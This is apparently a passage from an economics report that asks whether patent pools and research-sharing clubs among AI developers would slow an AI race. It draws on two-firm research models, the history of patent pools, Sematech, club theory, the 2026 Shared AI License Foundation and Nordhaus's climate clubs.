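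These models leave out the prize for getting ahead and the risk that research causes a disaster. An AI race has both, and either can reverse the result.

Suppose the example also includes a prize, and a firm's expected winnings rise by *w* for every unit by which its costs fall further than its rival's. If the firms share nothing and set their own budgets, both do more research to try to get ahead. As in Gan's model, the prize makes no difference if they share everything or set their budgets jointly.

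So the prize speeds up the race but doesn't change the results for the three clubs in the table. When discoveries add up, a club that both shares and coordinates reduces costs by 28.6. For a race to reduce costs by the same amount, *w* would have to be about 57, which is as much as one more unit of savings would earn the firm in ordinary sales. With a bigger prize, even the fastest club would slow progress. If spending adds up instead, and nothing leaks between rivals, any prize is enough to make the race faster than every club.

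Other models give similar results. Hinloopen notes that if only the first successful innovator will make a profit, firms may decide together not to race. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) studies firms that choose among projects that might fail. It finds that when competition is intense, a venture makes innovation more likely only if spillovers are strong enough. Firms try harder as rivals if the value of escaping competition by being the only one to succeed is large compared with what they gain by innovating together. When competition is soft, a venture makes innovation more likely even if there would be no spillovers without it. A club should therefore slow the AI race more if the winner would take nearly everything than if several companies would do well.

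Suppose instead that there is no prize, and that each one-unit fall in the two firms' average costs adds *h* to each firm's expected losses from a disaster. If a firm keeps its discoveries to itself, cutting its own costs by one more unit lowers the average by half a unit, so its expected losses rise by *h*/2. If it shares them and discoveries add up, the average falls by a whole unit and its expected losses rise by *h*. Sharing therefore makes research twice as dangerous for the firm that does it, and less profitable too. Firms with joint budgets count the losses to both.

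Working through the same steps as before gives these falls in unit cost:

| Arrangement | Discoveries add up, *h* = 10 | Discoveries add up, *h* = 20 | Spending adds up, *h* = 10 | Spending adds up, *h* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, separate budgets | 11.1 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 6.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| No sharing, joint budgets | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
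| Full sharing, joint budgets | 15.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |

With an *h* of 10, the progress that rivals made in the original example would cost each of them 125 in expected losses, or about 11% of its profit. That danger isn't enormous, but it is enough to break the tie between sharing everything and sharing nothing. Any *h* above zero would break the tie, because the danger is a stronger deterrent to a firm that shares than to one that doesn't.

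The club that both shares and coordinates can be faster or slower than the race. If discoveries add up, it is still faster when *h* is 10 and becomes slower only when *h* is above about 14. If spending adds up, it is slower at any *h* above zero, again assuming that nothing leaks between rivals.

However, *h* includes only what the firms stand to lose. If a disaster would mostly hurt other people, *h* could be close to zero while the true danger was enormous, and joint budgets could speed the club up when it ought to slow down. The labs in Gan's model avoid this problem because they would lose everything in a catastrophe.

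Joint budgets are therefore risky, because their effect depends on how much the members have to lose. Full sharing with separate budgets is safer. In both two-firm models, it never leads to faster progress than having no club, however much leaks between rivals, and this holds even if the members fear no harm. The sharing must be full, because if discoveries add up and the danger is small, a club that moved its members from sharing nothing to sharing half would speed them up.

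## What past patent pools and research consortia did to innovation

American firms have pooled patents since 1856. Several economic studies found that innovation in an industry slowed after a pool formed, but a study of seven recent pools found that it sped up. Patent sharing may not fully explain these changes, because many pools did other things too, and some sued outsiders or divided up markets.

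### Sewing machines

The first American pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, lasted from 1856 to 1877. Building an up-to-date machine required nine of its patents, and the pool made them cheaper to license.

Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that the sewing machine pool seems to have discouraged patenting, especially by its own members, even though lower fees should have encouraged people to improve the machines. Sewing speeds, measured in stitches per minute, also improved more slowly once the pool existed, and progress picked up again only after it dissolved.

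Firms outside the pool paid higher fees than members and were more likely to be sued. Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, report that this pushed new firms towards inferior technologies that the pool didn't cover. Outsiders therefore kept competing, using worse machines.

A single pool is weak evidence, particularly as the American Civil War fell within its lifetime.

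### Twenty pools under the New Deal

The same two economists later studied 20 pools that formed in the 1930s, in industries ranging from hydraulic pumps to furniture slip covers. At the time, the American government tolerated cooperation between competitors, hoping it would help the economy recover from the Great Depression. Firms could therefore form pools that antitrust authorities would normally have stopped.

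The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Lampe and Moser compared 433 subclasses that contained at least one pooled patent with 828 closely related ones that contained none, using 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948. Before the pools formed, patenting in the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, average yearly applications per subclass fell from 2.54 to 2.40 in the pool group and rose from 2.70 to 2.94 in the comparison group.

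If the pool subclasses would otherwise have grown like the others, each lost 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38 applications a year. With controls for the year and for differences between subclasses, the estimated loss is 0.40 applications a year, or 16%. The study's best-known figure is that each additional pooled patent in a subclass was associated with 14% fewer applications. The published version, *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2016), kept that figure.

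The decline in patenting grew over time, from an average of 9% in a pool's first five years to 17% after that. When Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited, the 14% decline shrank only to 11%, which suggests that firms weren't just filing fewer trivial patents.

Nearly all of the decline came from subclasses in which the pool had combined patents from more than one firm:

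| Pooled patents in the subclass | Number of subclasses | Applications a year before the pool | Applications a year after | Estimated effect of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, from different firms | 38 | 4.20 | 2.60 | 56% fewer |
| Several, all from one firm | 68 | 2.93 | 2.80 | Not statistically significant |
| Only one | 327 | 2.27 | 2.29 | Not statistically significant |

The 56% figure is the loss of 1.89 applications a year divided by the average of 3.38 over the whole period. Relative to the 4.20 a year before the pools formed, the loss is 45%. The loss is large by either measure, but the estimate is based on only 38 subclasses.

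This decline is weaker evidence that sharing ends a race than it looks, because outsiders made about 97% of the inventions in the data. When Lampe and Moser left out all pool members' patents, the decline was still 14%. Members may have relaxed because they could use each other's work, but that can't explain why outsiders invented less.

Lampe and Moser found two other explanations in court records. Some pools sued their competitors. Two furniture slipcover makers filed their first lawsuit nine days after forming a pool, and had sued four competitors by 1941. Other pools divided up the market. Five machine tool makers agreed on which of them would sell each kind of tool, and an American maker of aircraft instruments agreed to keep its carburettors out of Europe if European firms kept theirs out of North America.

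An AI club could also slow research in the ways the New Deal patent pools did, but only by attacking outsiders or ending competition between its members. The argument for a club is that sharing alone would be enough to slow research, and the New Deal pools don't test that.

### Colour film

Colour film shows in more detail how a pool affected its members' research. In the early 1930s, Technicolor dominated colour film with a special camera that ran three strips of film at once. Using it added about 30% to the cost of an average feature. Technicolor and Kodak were each trying to develop a single-strip film that would work in an ordinary camera.

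In June 1934 Kodak and Technicolor pooled their patents, and work on cheaper single-strip colour film slowed. Kodak spent $15 million on colour film between 1921 and 1948, an average of just over $500,000 a year. It spent more than $3 million in 1948, the year after the US Justice Department filed a complaint against the two firms. Settlements in 1948 and 1950 opened up the patents, and in 1950 Kodak brought out a single-strip film good enough for commercial film-makers. The share of American films in colour rose from 20% that year to 58% in 1954.

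Kodak and Technicolor stopped racing, which seems to have delayed the technology by years. But until 1945 they also had an agreement that Kodak would not process wide single-strip film commercially, so Kodak had little reason to hurry whether or not it could use Technicolor's patents. The Second World War and the spread of television also make it hard to say how much of the delay and the later boom the pool caused.

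Technicolor had a profitable older product that the new film would have replaced. AI developers might be in a similar position if they already earned a lot from existing models, but their position would be much less similar if they were losing money and needed the next model to attract customers.

### Complements and substitutes

A pool's effect on fees depends on whether its patents are complements, which a manufacturer needs together, or substitutes, which do the same job. Lerner and Tirole made this distinction central to the economics of patent pools in 2004.

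Suppose that manufacturers will sell 100 − *R* units of a product if they pay a total royalty of *R* on each. Two firms own one patent each, and the product needs both. If the firms set their royalties separately, each picks the *r* that maximises

*r* × (100 − *r* − the other firm's royalty).

Both patent owners end up charging a royalty of 33.3 a unit. Manufacturers pay 66.7 a unit in total and sell 33.3 units, and each owner earns 1,111. A pool would charge 50 a unit for the two patents together. Manufacturers would then sell 50 units, and each owner would earn 1,250. The pool is better for everyone because an owner acting alone ignores the sales the other owner loses when it charges a higher royalty.

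Now suppose that manufacturers need only one of the two patents. Separate owners would undercut each other until royalties were close to zero, while a pool would still charge 50. This pool protects its members from competition at the manufacturers' expense.

Pooling substitutes can also weaken the incentive to do research. The owner of one of two substitutes can win all the business by improving its version, but gains much less if a pool already pays it a share whichever version people use. In an earlier draft of *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, Lampe and Moser concluded that the decline in the New Deal industries came from fields where competing firms had pooled substitutes.

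Rival AI models are mostly substitutes, since a customer usually needs only one for a given task. Two labs' methods for training the same kind of model may also be substitutes, but a better training method and a better way of running chips can be worth more together. A club that shared finished models would therefore be more likely to slow its members than one that shared research, since the research might give each member something it lacked.

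The distinction doesn't explain every case, though. The nine essential sewing machine patents were complements, and the pool made them cheaper, as the theory predicts, but innovation still seems to have slowed.

### The aircraft pool of 1917

American aircraft manufacturers ran the pool that most resembles the proposed AI club. They shared future patents as well as existing ones and charged each other nothing for most of them.

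The American aircraft patent pool grew out of a dispute over the Wright brothers' patent on keeping an aeroplane level by twisting its wings. In 1909 they sued Glenn Curtiss, a rival who used hinged flaps instead, and in 1914 Orville Wright won. Curtiss then changed his design slightly, so the litigation had to start again. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) reports that as the United States prepared to enter the First World War, the company that had inherited the Wright patent was demanding $1,000 for each aeroplane. The government urged manufacturers to settle, and Congress passed a law under which it could have taken the patents. The pool formed in July 1917 and soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*.

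Members of the aircraft patent pool at first paid $200 for each aeroplane they built, most of which went to the owners of the Wright and Curtiss patents. Members could charge for a later invention only if arbitrators agreed it was a major advance. Between 1929 and 1935, members took 159 patents to arbitration. The arbitrators refused payment for 87 and awarded it for 51.

#### Did it break a deadlock?

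Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, dispute the usual account that the patent pool freed American aviation from paralysing lawsuits. If that account is right, a club of rivals sped up a technology. They argue that there was no deadlock, and that government officials invented it to justify forcing down royalties in a market where the government was the main buyer. The Wrights had licensed their patent widely, and never stopped Curtiss from building aeroplanes, even after they won in court.

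Patent Progress's *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes this, citing a December 1916 *New York Times* report that the Wright company wanted at least $10,000 a year from each manufacturer. The newspaper warned that many might have to close. The Patent Progress author had been a lawyer for a technology trade association, but the newspaper report is still evidence of a threat.

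A patent holder's threat to charge too much doesn't show that progress stopped. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015) quotes the historian Tom Crouch, who found little solid evidence that the patent suits had seriously affected American aviation, though he accepted that it had fallen far behind Europe's by 1917.

The patent pool may even have slowed the aircraft industry down. Katznelson and Howells noted in *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), on Oxford University Press's blog, that patenting declined after 1917 and that aircraft sales grew little for a decade. They offered the pool's role in this as a hypothesis for others to investigate. The end of the war is an obvious alternative explanation, since military orders largely stopped and cheap surplus aircraft from Europe competed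 with new American ones.

For an AI club, the deadlock matters less than it might seem, since Calvin and Leung knew of no comparable patent war in AI.

#### Did it stop manufacturers from competing?

In 1972 the Justice Department sued the pool's members, arguing that they would have done more research without it. Donald Baker, a department official, called the pool "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". He meant this as a criticism, but it's almost exactly what supporters of an AI club would want. A settlement ended the pool in 1975.

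Bittlingmayer doubts that the aircraft patent pool held back progress. It covered the structure of aircraft but not engines or instruments, and manufacturers could still win customers with better designs. Douglas's share of the aircraft in American airline fleets rose from zero in 1932 to 93% in 1944, then fell to 27% in 1965. Over roughly the same period, the cruising speed of airliners rose from less than 200 miles an hour to more than 500. Between 1968 and 1972, patents in the pool made up less than 8% of new American aerospace patents.

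Bittlingmayer had no comparison industry, so he can't rule out that aviation would have advanced even faster without the patent pool. Vaughan, an earlier writer on patents, thought that sharing took away each member's incentive to make basic inventions. Bittlingmayer answers that Vaughan's examples don't support this. For instance, Vaughan pointed out that an outsider had invented the jet engine, but the pool didn't cover engines.

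The aircraft pool shows that firms can share patents for more than half a century and still compete fiercely. A patent pool among AI developers would probably leave them just as free to race, because most of what gives them a lead isn't in their patents.

Bittlingmayer also worked out when a firm would agree to share its patents for free. In his example, a firm that charges for a patent collects three eighths of what the patent is worth to the user. The user keeps three eighths, and the remaining quarter is lost because the royalty discourages some uses. A firm that joins a free pool gives up the three eighths it collected on its own patents and gains the five eighths it was missing on the other members' patents. It should join if their patents are worth more to it than 60% of what its own are worth to them.

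A firm that is far ahead will fail this test unless the others pay it, which is probably why the pool paid the Wright and Curtiss companies. A club might also have to pay a leading AI developer. But a developer that expected to be paid for its next breakthrough would still have a reason to make it before the others, so the payments would keep part of the race going.

### Pools that led to more innovation

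*Collaborative Promotion of Technology Standards and the Impact on Innovation, Industry Structure* (Vakili, 2016) examines seven patent pools formed between 1997 and 2004. The pools covered technology standards, which are rules that let products from different companies work together, such as MPEG-2 for video compression. Using matched comparisons and changes over time, Vakili estimated that the pools raised the rate of follow-on innovation by about 14% on average.

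Vakili's figure is the average effect of forming a pool on inventions that build on a standard, so it isn't simply the reverse of Lampe and Moser's 14%, which is a fall for each additional patent in a pool.

Since the 1990s, American regulators have wanted patent pools to include only essential patents that aren't substitutes for one another, and to offer outsiders the same licence terms as members. When a pool covers a technical standard, a firm can get one licence instead of negotiating with ten or more owners, and can be fairly confident that others will use the same standard.

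Most of the new activity came from companies unlike the big AI developers. Specialised technology firms contributed a disproportionate share of the increase, and most of the new entrants among them were startups. Firms that did everything from developing technology to making finished products innovated less. An AI developer that trains its own models, runs them and sells them to the public is closer to this last group.

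So a pool could slow the firms at the centre of an industry while speeding up the industry as a whole. If the same happened in AI, developers that shared a model with everyone might feel less need to replace it, while thousands of other companies built products on it. That would satisfy someone who wanted only to slow the frontier, but not someone worried about dangerous uses of existing models.

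The other evidence on recent pools is mixed. Lampe and Moser cite a qualitative study by Flamm (2012) that found more innovation in compact discs after a pool formed. They also cite Ceccagnoli, Forman and Wen (2012), who found that slightly more firms entered the areas of open-source software where IBM had put patents into a pool. But Joshi and Nerkar (2011) found that innovation in optical disc drives, which also had a pool, declined about as much as it did in sewing machines.

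Drawing on Joshi and Nerkar, Vakili gives two reasons why even a modern pool might discourage research. Licensees often have to give the pool cheap rights to any improvement they make to the standard, so they keep less of the reward. Firms that already earn money from a standard may also not want to develop its replacement. An AI club would ask its members for similar rights to their improvements, so the optical disc result is at least as relevant to a club as Vakili's average.

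### Sematech and research spending

Unlike a patent pool, the American chipmakers' consortium Sematech shared some of the research itself. Irwin and Klenow (1996), as reported by Lampe and Moser, estimated that Sematech led its members to cut their total research spending by $300 million a year.

The cut could be a sign of free-riding, but it could also mean that members stopped duplicating each other's work. One of Sematech's main advantages was that it could test new manufacturing equipment once for all its members.

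As in the two-firm models, Sematech's members could have spent less without their chips improving more slowly. So although Irwin and Klenow's figure is good evidence that a club would reduce effort, it doesn't show that development would slow.

### The rush before a pool forms

A pool can also change what firms do before it exists. In Dequiedt and Versaevel's model, firms that expect a pool invest more in research as its formation approaches, because a place in the pool is an extra reward for that research.

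The rush can be worse if members divide royalties by the number of patents each contributes. If two firms contribute five patents each, each gets half the royalties. One of them could raise its share to about 55% by adding a sixth patent, even for a trivial invention.

Lampe and Moser found signs of such a rush in the New Deal industries. Applications were about 9% higher for each patent that later entered a pool in the year before the pool formed, the only earlier year with a statistically significant difference. The rise was too small to explain the long decline that followed. It also lost significance when they excluded two subclasses with unusually many pooled patents, so it may reflect one or two industries rather than a general pattern.

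The danger for AI is greater than a few extra patents, because developers might speed up their work while they negotiated a club. They would have a strong reason to do so if they expected the club to give its most capable members more votes or money, or to admit only developers above a certain level. A long and public negotiation could therefore intensify the race before the club had a chance to ease it. The founders could reduce this risk by basing each member's share on its position at a past date, or by giving all members equal shares.

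### How far the record applies to AI

Most of these studies count patents, which are a poor measure of the pace of innovation. A firm may patent less because it no longer needs patents to defend itself, or because it has started to keep its inventions secret. Patent counts can also understate a slowdown. In the film industry, each pooled patent was associated with only 4.5% fewer applications, although the pool may have delayed cheap colour film by years. Someone trying to slow AI would need to know the delay in months, and nobody can work that out from a 14% fall in patenting.

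Many old patent pools covered their members' future inventions as well as existing ones, as an AI club would have to. Sixteen of the 20 New Deal pools required members to contribute later patents on related technology, and the aircraft pool shared future patents for nearly six decades.

A better objection is that pool members gained only permission to use published inventions, whereas members of an AI club would get one another's unpublished work. Sharing that work could reduce the reward for being first much more than a patent pool does, but it could also help members progress much faster. Of the cases here, only Sematech involved sharing much unpublished research, and Irwin and Klenow's figure for it measures spending. The AI patent pool, which has existed since April 2026, is too young for a study like Lampe and Moser's, which used patents from the ten years before the first pool formed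 and the ten years after the last.

None of these firms had to worry that a competitor's research might cause a catastrophe, which is the fear that makes the labs in Gan's model slow down. Kodak and Technicolor could gain from delay only by protecting their profits. A club of AI developers who feared a catastrophe might therefore slow down more than any pool in the historical record. Without that fear, its members would have about the same reasons to slow down as these firms had, and the clearest slowdowns in the past came from pools that also restricted competition.

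## What a club can keep from outsiders, and whom it admits

Firms will join a club only if members get something that outsiders don't. The members also have to decide how many others to let in, because if every firm joins, there are no outsiders left for members to have an advantage over. Economists have a theory of how clubs make these choices, but they developed it mostly for shared facilities such as swimming pools and golf courses.

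### Buchanan's theory of clubs

A sandwich is a private good because once one person eats it, nobody else can. Street lighting is close to a pure public good because one more pedestrian takes no light from the others, and the town can't switch the lamps off just for people who haven't paid. A swimming pool is a club good because a fair number of people can share it and a fence can keep others out.

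The economist James Buchanan set out a theory of such goods in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). He had noticed that rich communities have private swimming pools while poorer ones organise shared pools, and he asked how many people should share one.

Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. Buchanan's rule is to keep admitting people until the saving from splitting the cost one more way equals the loss from the extra crowding. Suppose a pool costs *C* a year and *s* identical members split the bill, so that each pays *C*/*s*. One more member saves each of the others about *C*/*s*². If the extra crowding costs each of them *k*, the best size is where

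*C*/*s*² = *k*.

For a pool that costs $3,600 a year, with a *k* of $1, the best size is 60 members. Suppose each member would value an empty pool at $200. With 60 members, each pays $60 for a pool worth $140 to them and gains $80. With 30 members, the pool is less crowded, but each pays $120 and gains only $50. With 90 members, each pays just $40, but crowding reduces the gain to $70.

Sandler (2013), in *Buchanan clubs*, explains that members also have to decide how big a pool to build at the same time as they decide how many people to admit, because a bigger pool has room for more people and needs more people to pay for it. He also defines club goods more strictly than many economists do. He excludes pay television, because one more viewer doesn't make the service worse for the others, so there is no reason to limit the number. He also excludes some kinds of information, because nobody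 can keep them from outsiders.

An AI research finding is much like pay television, in that a training method works just as well when ten labs use it as when one does. If only that mattered, Buchanan's rule would give the labs no reason to keep anyone out. In a race, however, labs also value their lead over outsiders, which is worth less to each lab as more of them share the method and disappears once every lab has it.

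### How many labs to let in

Gan's formula for the odds of winning gives a rough idea of how much a new member dilutes that lead. Suppose that two of Gan's three labs share everything and are a year ahead of the third. With κ at 0.075, each of the two has a 41.6% chance of winning the prize, which falls to 33.3% if they let the third lab in and it catches up. The prize is half of what the labs stand to gain in Gan's calibration. If all three labs split the other half equally in either case, letting the third lab in lowers each existing member's expected payoff by about 11%.

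The two members might still want to admit the third lab, because a lab inside the club has less reason to race. They break even if letting it in raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about an eighth, for example from 70% to 79%. This is Buchanan's condition with safety replacing the saving on the bill. The third lab's findings would also be worth something, so the required increase is slightly smaller. But members who think the danger is small will probably keep it out.

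A club that is supposed to slow the race can't afford to be so choosy. Gan considers only the case in which every lab shares, but the argument extends to a club of some of them. Suppose *s* out of *N* level labs share everything at once, while the others keep their research private. If one member does extra research, the club arrives sooner by only 1/*s* of the time that a lab working alone would have saved. Arriving sooner also helps only against the *N* − *s* labs outside. So a member stops slowing down where

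*V* = [*Nr* + κ(*N* − *s*)π] / *s*.

With one member this is Gan's formula for racing labs, and with all *N* it becomes *V* = *r*, the rule that suits all of them best. For five labs, with Gan's values for everything else, it gives:

| Labs in the club | Members slow until *V* falls to |
|---|---|
| No club | 16.3% a month |
| 2 of 5 | 6.3% a month |
| 3 of 5 | 2.9% a month |
| 4 of 5 | 1.3% a month |
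| All 5 | 0.25% a month |

Even a club of two weakens its members' incentive to race quite a lot. But with four labs inside, the *V* at which members stop slowing down is still five times as high as it would be if the fifth joined, and the fifth is still racing. The figures also assume that the labs are level, so they are of little use for predicting what members would do once an outsider had pulled ahead.

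A club therefore slows a race most when it includes every developer with a real chance of winning. Its members may be better off leaving out a developer that is a year behind, and the same membership serves both aims only if the members are frightened enough.

Secrets also get harder to keep as a club grows. If each member has a 5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, a club of three has an 86% chance of keeping it for the year, and a club of nine has a 63% chance. So each lab a club adds to slow the race also makes it more likely that the remaining outsiders will get the findings anyway.

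### The Shared AI License Foundation

AI developers already have something that looks like an intellectual property club. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, announced its launch on 8 April and named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech as its founders. The other members that month were Block, Figma, eBay and TD Bank, according to the patent attorney firm Marks & Clerk.

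OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI were all outside SAIL, Scherer (2026) reported in April in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*. SAIL was still looking for members at the end of May, according to Scherer (2026) in *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook*.

Members license patents to one another worldwide and charge no royalties. The licence is non-exclusive, so a patent's owner can still license it to anyone else. CMS explain that a member can't transfer its licence or grant sublicences, which stops outsiders from getting the patents through a friendly member. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies, whereas settling a patent dispute typically costs millions.

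The licence covers foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) and their supporting software, including training software. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model for a particular field. Genentech, for instance, wouldn't have to share a patent on using a foundation model to design drugs.

CMS call SAIL a patent pool, but Scherer says it isn't one, because nobody pays royalties. In practice it works like a cross-licence with nine parties.

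#### Who contributes the patents

Scherer also reports estimates by LexisNexis, a legal data company, of which patents would qualify. IBM owns 60.2% of them, Microsoft 31.7% and Anthropic 0.3%. But Anthropic contributes the largest share of its own patents, about 41%, compared with 4.3% for IBM and 3% for Microsoft. Block, Figma and Genentech have hardly patented this kind of technology, so they contribute almost nothing in return for a licence to thousands, or perhaps only hundreds, of other companies' inventions.

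The number of patents is unclear because Scherer writes that the members hold more than 33,000 on foundational AI, and this can't be right. If 33,000 patents qualified, IBM would own about 20,000 of them. Since those are only 4.3% of its patents, it would have more than 460,000 altogether, which is implausible for any company. SAIL's own announcement says that its members have filed or acquired over 33,000 patent families since 2019, and doesn't say that all of them concern AI models. (A family is the set of patents that protect one invention in different countries.)

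If the members' portfolios totaled 33,000 patent families, the LexisNexis percentages would imply that about 1,100 qualify and that Anthropic contributed three or four. The members also own older patents, so the true numbers are probably higher, but Anthropic is unlikely to have contributed more than a few dozen.

#### Why SAIL wants more members

Linda Biel of Jamster Capital, which runs SAIL, says SAIL is modeled on the Open Invention Network. The network protects Linux, a free operating system, from patent lawsuits. Its thousands of members agree not to use their patents against Linux software, and each gets the same promise from all the others.

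Every company that joins such a network makes the existing members a little safer and takes nothing from them, so by Buchanan's rule the members have no reason to stop admitting more. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Scherer that SAIL's membership could "snowball" for this reason. SAIL's fee may slow that growth, since the Open Invention Network grew by offering free membership.

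The Agentic AI Foundation, to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Block donated software, has grown much faster. OpenAI listed Google and Microsoft among the foundation's first supporters, and by October it had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). It looks after open standards for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, and a standard becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Neither group gets crowded, probably because neither shares anything that gives a lab its lead.

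SAIL's managers seem least sure about admitting Chinese developers. Biel told Scherer that SAIL hadn't ruled them out, but didn't want to admit anyone with "a history of not respecting IP rights". Yehua Zhang, a lawyer who practises in China, has responded by urging the Chinese government to set up a similar patent-sharing pool of its own.

Buchanan's theory predicts something like this. In his model, the people left out of one club form another, and everyone ends up in a club. That is harmless for swimming clubs, but if AI developers outside a club formed a second one, each club might slow down internally and still race the other.

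### Do patents keep a lab ahead?

A lab's lead does not come from its patents. IBM has far more patents than Anthropic but is not far ahead of it. Scherer cites Stanford University figures showing that China holds 74% of the AI patents filed between 2010 and 2024, yet the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are several months behind those in the United States.

IBM's membership also suggests that the patents aren't worth much to rivals. By Bittlingmayer's test, a firm should join a free pool only if it gets more than 60% of what it gives. If every qualifying patent is worth the same to every member, IBM fails the test by a factor of about seven, because for every 100 patents in SAIL, it gives about 60 to each of eight companies and gets 40 back. But the test assumes that a firm outside the pool could collect royalties on its patents. IBM probably joined because it didn't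 expect to collect much from these companies.

A lab also loses little by staying outside SAIL. OpenAI had already promised to use its patents only defensively, as Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* reported in 2024. A pledge is less secure than a licence, and the journal article *OpenAI’s patent pledge* points out that this one depends on how other companies behave and raises new questions of interpretation. Still, a rival that doesn't act against OpenAI has little to fear from its patents.

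AI companies do face more patent lawsuits than they did when Calvin and Leung wrote in 2020, but the recent ones come from elsewhere:

- A company called Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five AI patents, as Quinn (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, reported in September.
- A Texas technology company sued Anthropic over patents on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of a text against each other, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*.
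- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has sued Microsoft twice and Amazon once since May, according to Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*. The latest suit is about a chip in Microsoft's data centres.

None of these plaintiffs is a rival frontier lab. SAIL's licence doesn't bind them, and it wouldn't cover a dispute about a chip even between members. The licence could help if a member later sold its patents to a company that makes its money from lawsuits, because a buyer generally has to honour the licences a previous owner granted.

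A leading lab has good reasons to prefer secrecy to patents. The patent office normally publishes an application after 18 months, which is a long time in AI. It's also hard to catch a rival using a patented training method inside its own data centre. A trade secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it, but it gives no protection against a rival who works out the same thing independently.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) and found that firms in most industries also relied more on secrecy and on getting to market early than on patents.

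The things that could give a lab its lead differ in how easily a club can share them and how well it can fence them off:

| Source of a lead | Can members share it? | Can they keep it from outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Yes, with a licence | They can withhold permission, but anyone can read the patent |
| Trade secrets and model weights | Yes, by handing them over | Until somebody leaks them or, in the case of a method, rediscovers it |
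| Know-how | Slowly, by teaching | Until the people who have it change jobs |
| Computing power | Only by giving some up | Yes |

In Buchanan's terms, computing power is a private good. Know-how is hard to keep from outsiders because California, where many of the labs are, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secrets and model weights come closest to what a club would need, but SAIL covers neither.

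SAIL's members can therefore license their patents and keep the rest to themselves. Anthropic, one of the founders, sells closed models, whose weights it doesn't release. It didn't sign a July letter in which dozens of companies supported open-weight models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI and Google did sign, although most of their models are closed too.

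### Why SAIL is weak evidence for a brake

SAIL's founders want AI development to go faster. In their announcement, they promise to enable "rapid AI development" by saving members the cost of patent disputes. Castro suspects that Anthropic saw licensing as one obstacle to its progress, though he was guessing from outside the company.

SAIL speeds its members up if its founders are right about patents. Otherwise it does very little, because the members weren't suing one another anyway. It could slow them down only by making a lead less valuable, and it doesn't affect the main sources of a lead.

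SAIL is better evidence that rivals can agree on common terms. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft compete directly, and the founders took about a year to reach an agreement. But they agreed to share things they could easily spare. A lab that will license a few patents for free may still refuse to share its training methods.

### Making it costly to stay out

Even a club that shared trade secrets would have a problem with developers who preferred to race. A slower, safer pace is a public good, because the club can't keep its benefits from a lab that goes on racing.

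Climate policy has the same difficulty, because a country that keeps polluting still enjoys the cooler climate that other countries pay for. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out cost more than joining, so it doesn't have to match the carbon emitted in making the goods.

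Suppose ten identical countries are each deciding whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country 10 and produces benefits of 20, which all ten share equally. If every country cuts, each gains 20 − 10 = 10. But a country gets back only 2 from its own cut, so it loses 8 by making it. Now suppose the countries that cut form a club, and each member imposes a tariff that costs an outsider 1. Once nine countries are in, the tenth joins, because the tariffs would cost it 9 and cutting costs it only 8. With only five members, the tariffs cost an outsider 5, which isn't enough to make it join, and the existing members would do better to leave. If each tariff costs an outsider 2, five members are enough to bring in the rest.

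Nordhaus ran a more detailed version with 15 regions of the world. Without penalties, he found no stable club that did more than the minimum. With fairly small tariffs, a large club was stable and made deep cuts in emissions.

An intellectual property club would use access to its members' technology the way Nordhaus uses tariffs. But outsiders would have to lose a lot from exclusion for it to deter them. In the example from Gan's model, a lab that races in secret while two others go slowly expects about 40% more than if it had cooperated, so exclusion would have to take away more than 29% of what it expects from racing. Patents that hardly anyone enforces won't take away that much. Withholding research findings might deter a lab that is far behind, but the leading lab, which the club most needs to slow down, has the least need for other labs' findings.

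Withholding computing power would be a stronger threat, since even the leader needs chips. But SAIL's licence excludes hardware, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that many labs depend on, was outside the club. The threat may also be hard to believe, because a chipmaker that refuses to sell to a lab just loses the sale. A large country, by contrast, can gain from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers.

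Members would also need to know who was keeping to the agreement. Unlike a carbon price, the share of its chips that a lab uses for capability research is not public.

Governments could probably impose such penalties more easily than companies, since companies that jointly cut off a competitor may break competition law. Governments already form groups around AI. In June, the United States announced plans to expand one called Pax Silica (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). To work like a climate club, such a group would need its members to limit their own AI development first, and then penalise countries that refused to do the same.

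## Members who hold back, and members who leave

A member can let down an intellectual property club by doing little research and using what the others find. It can also do the research but hide its best results, or learn everything the others know and then leave.

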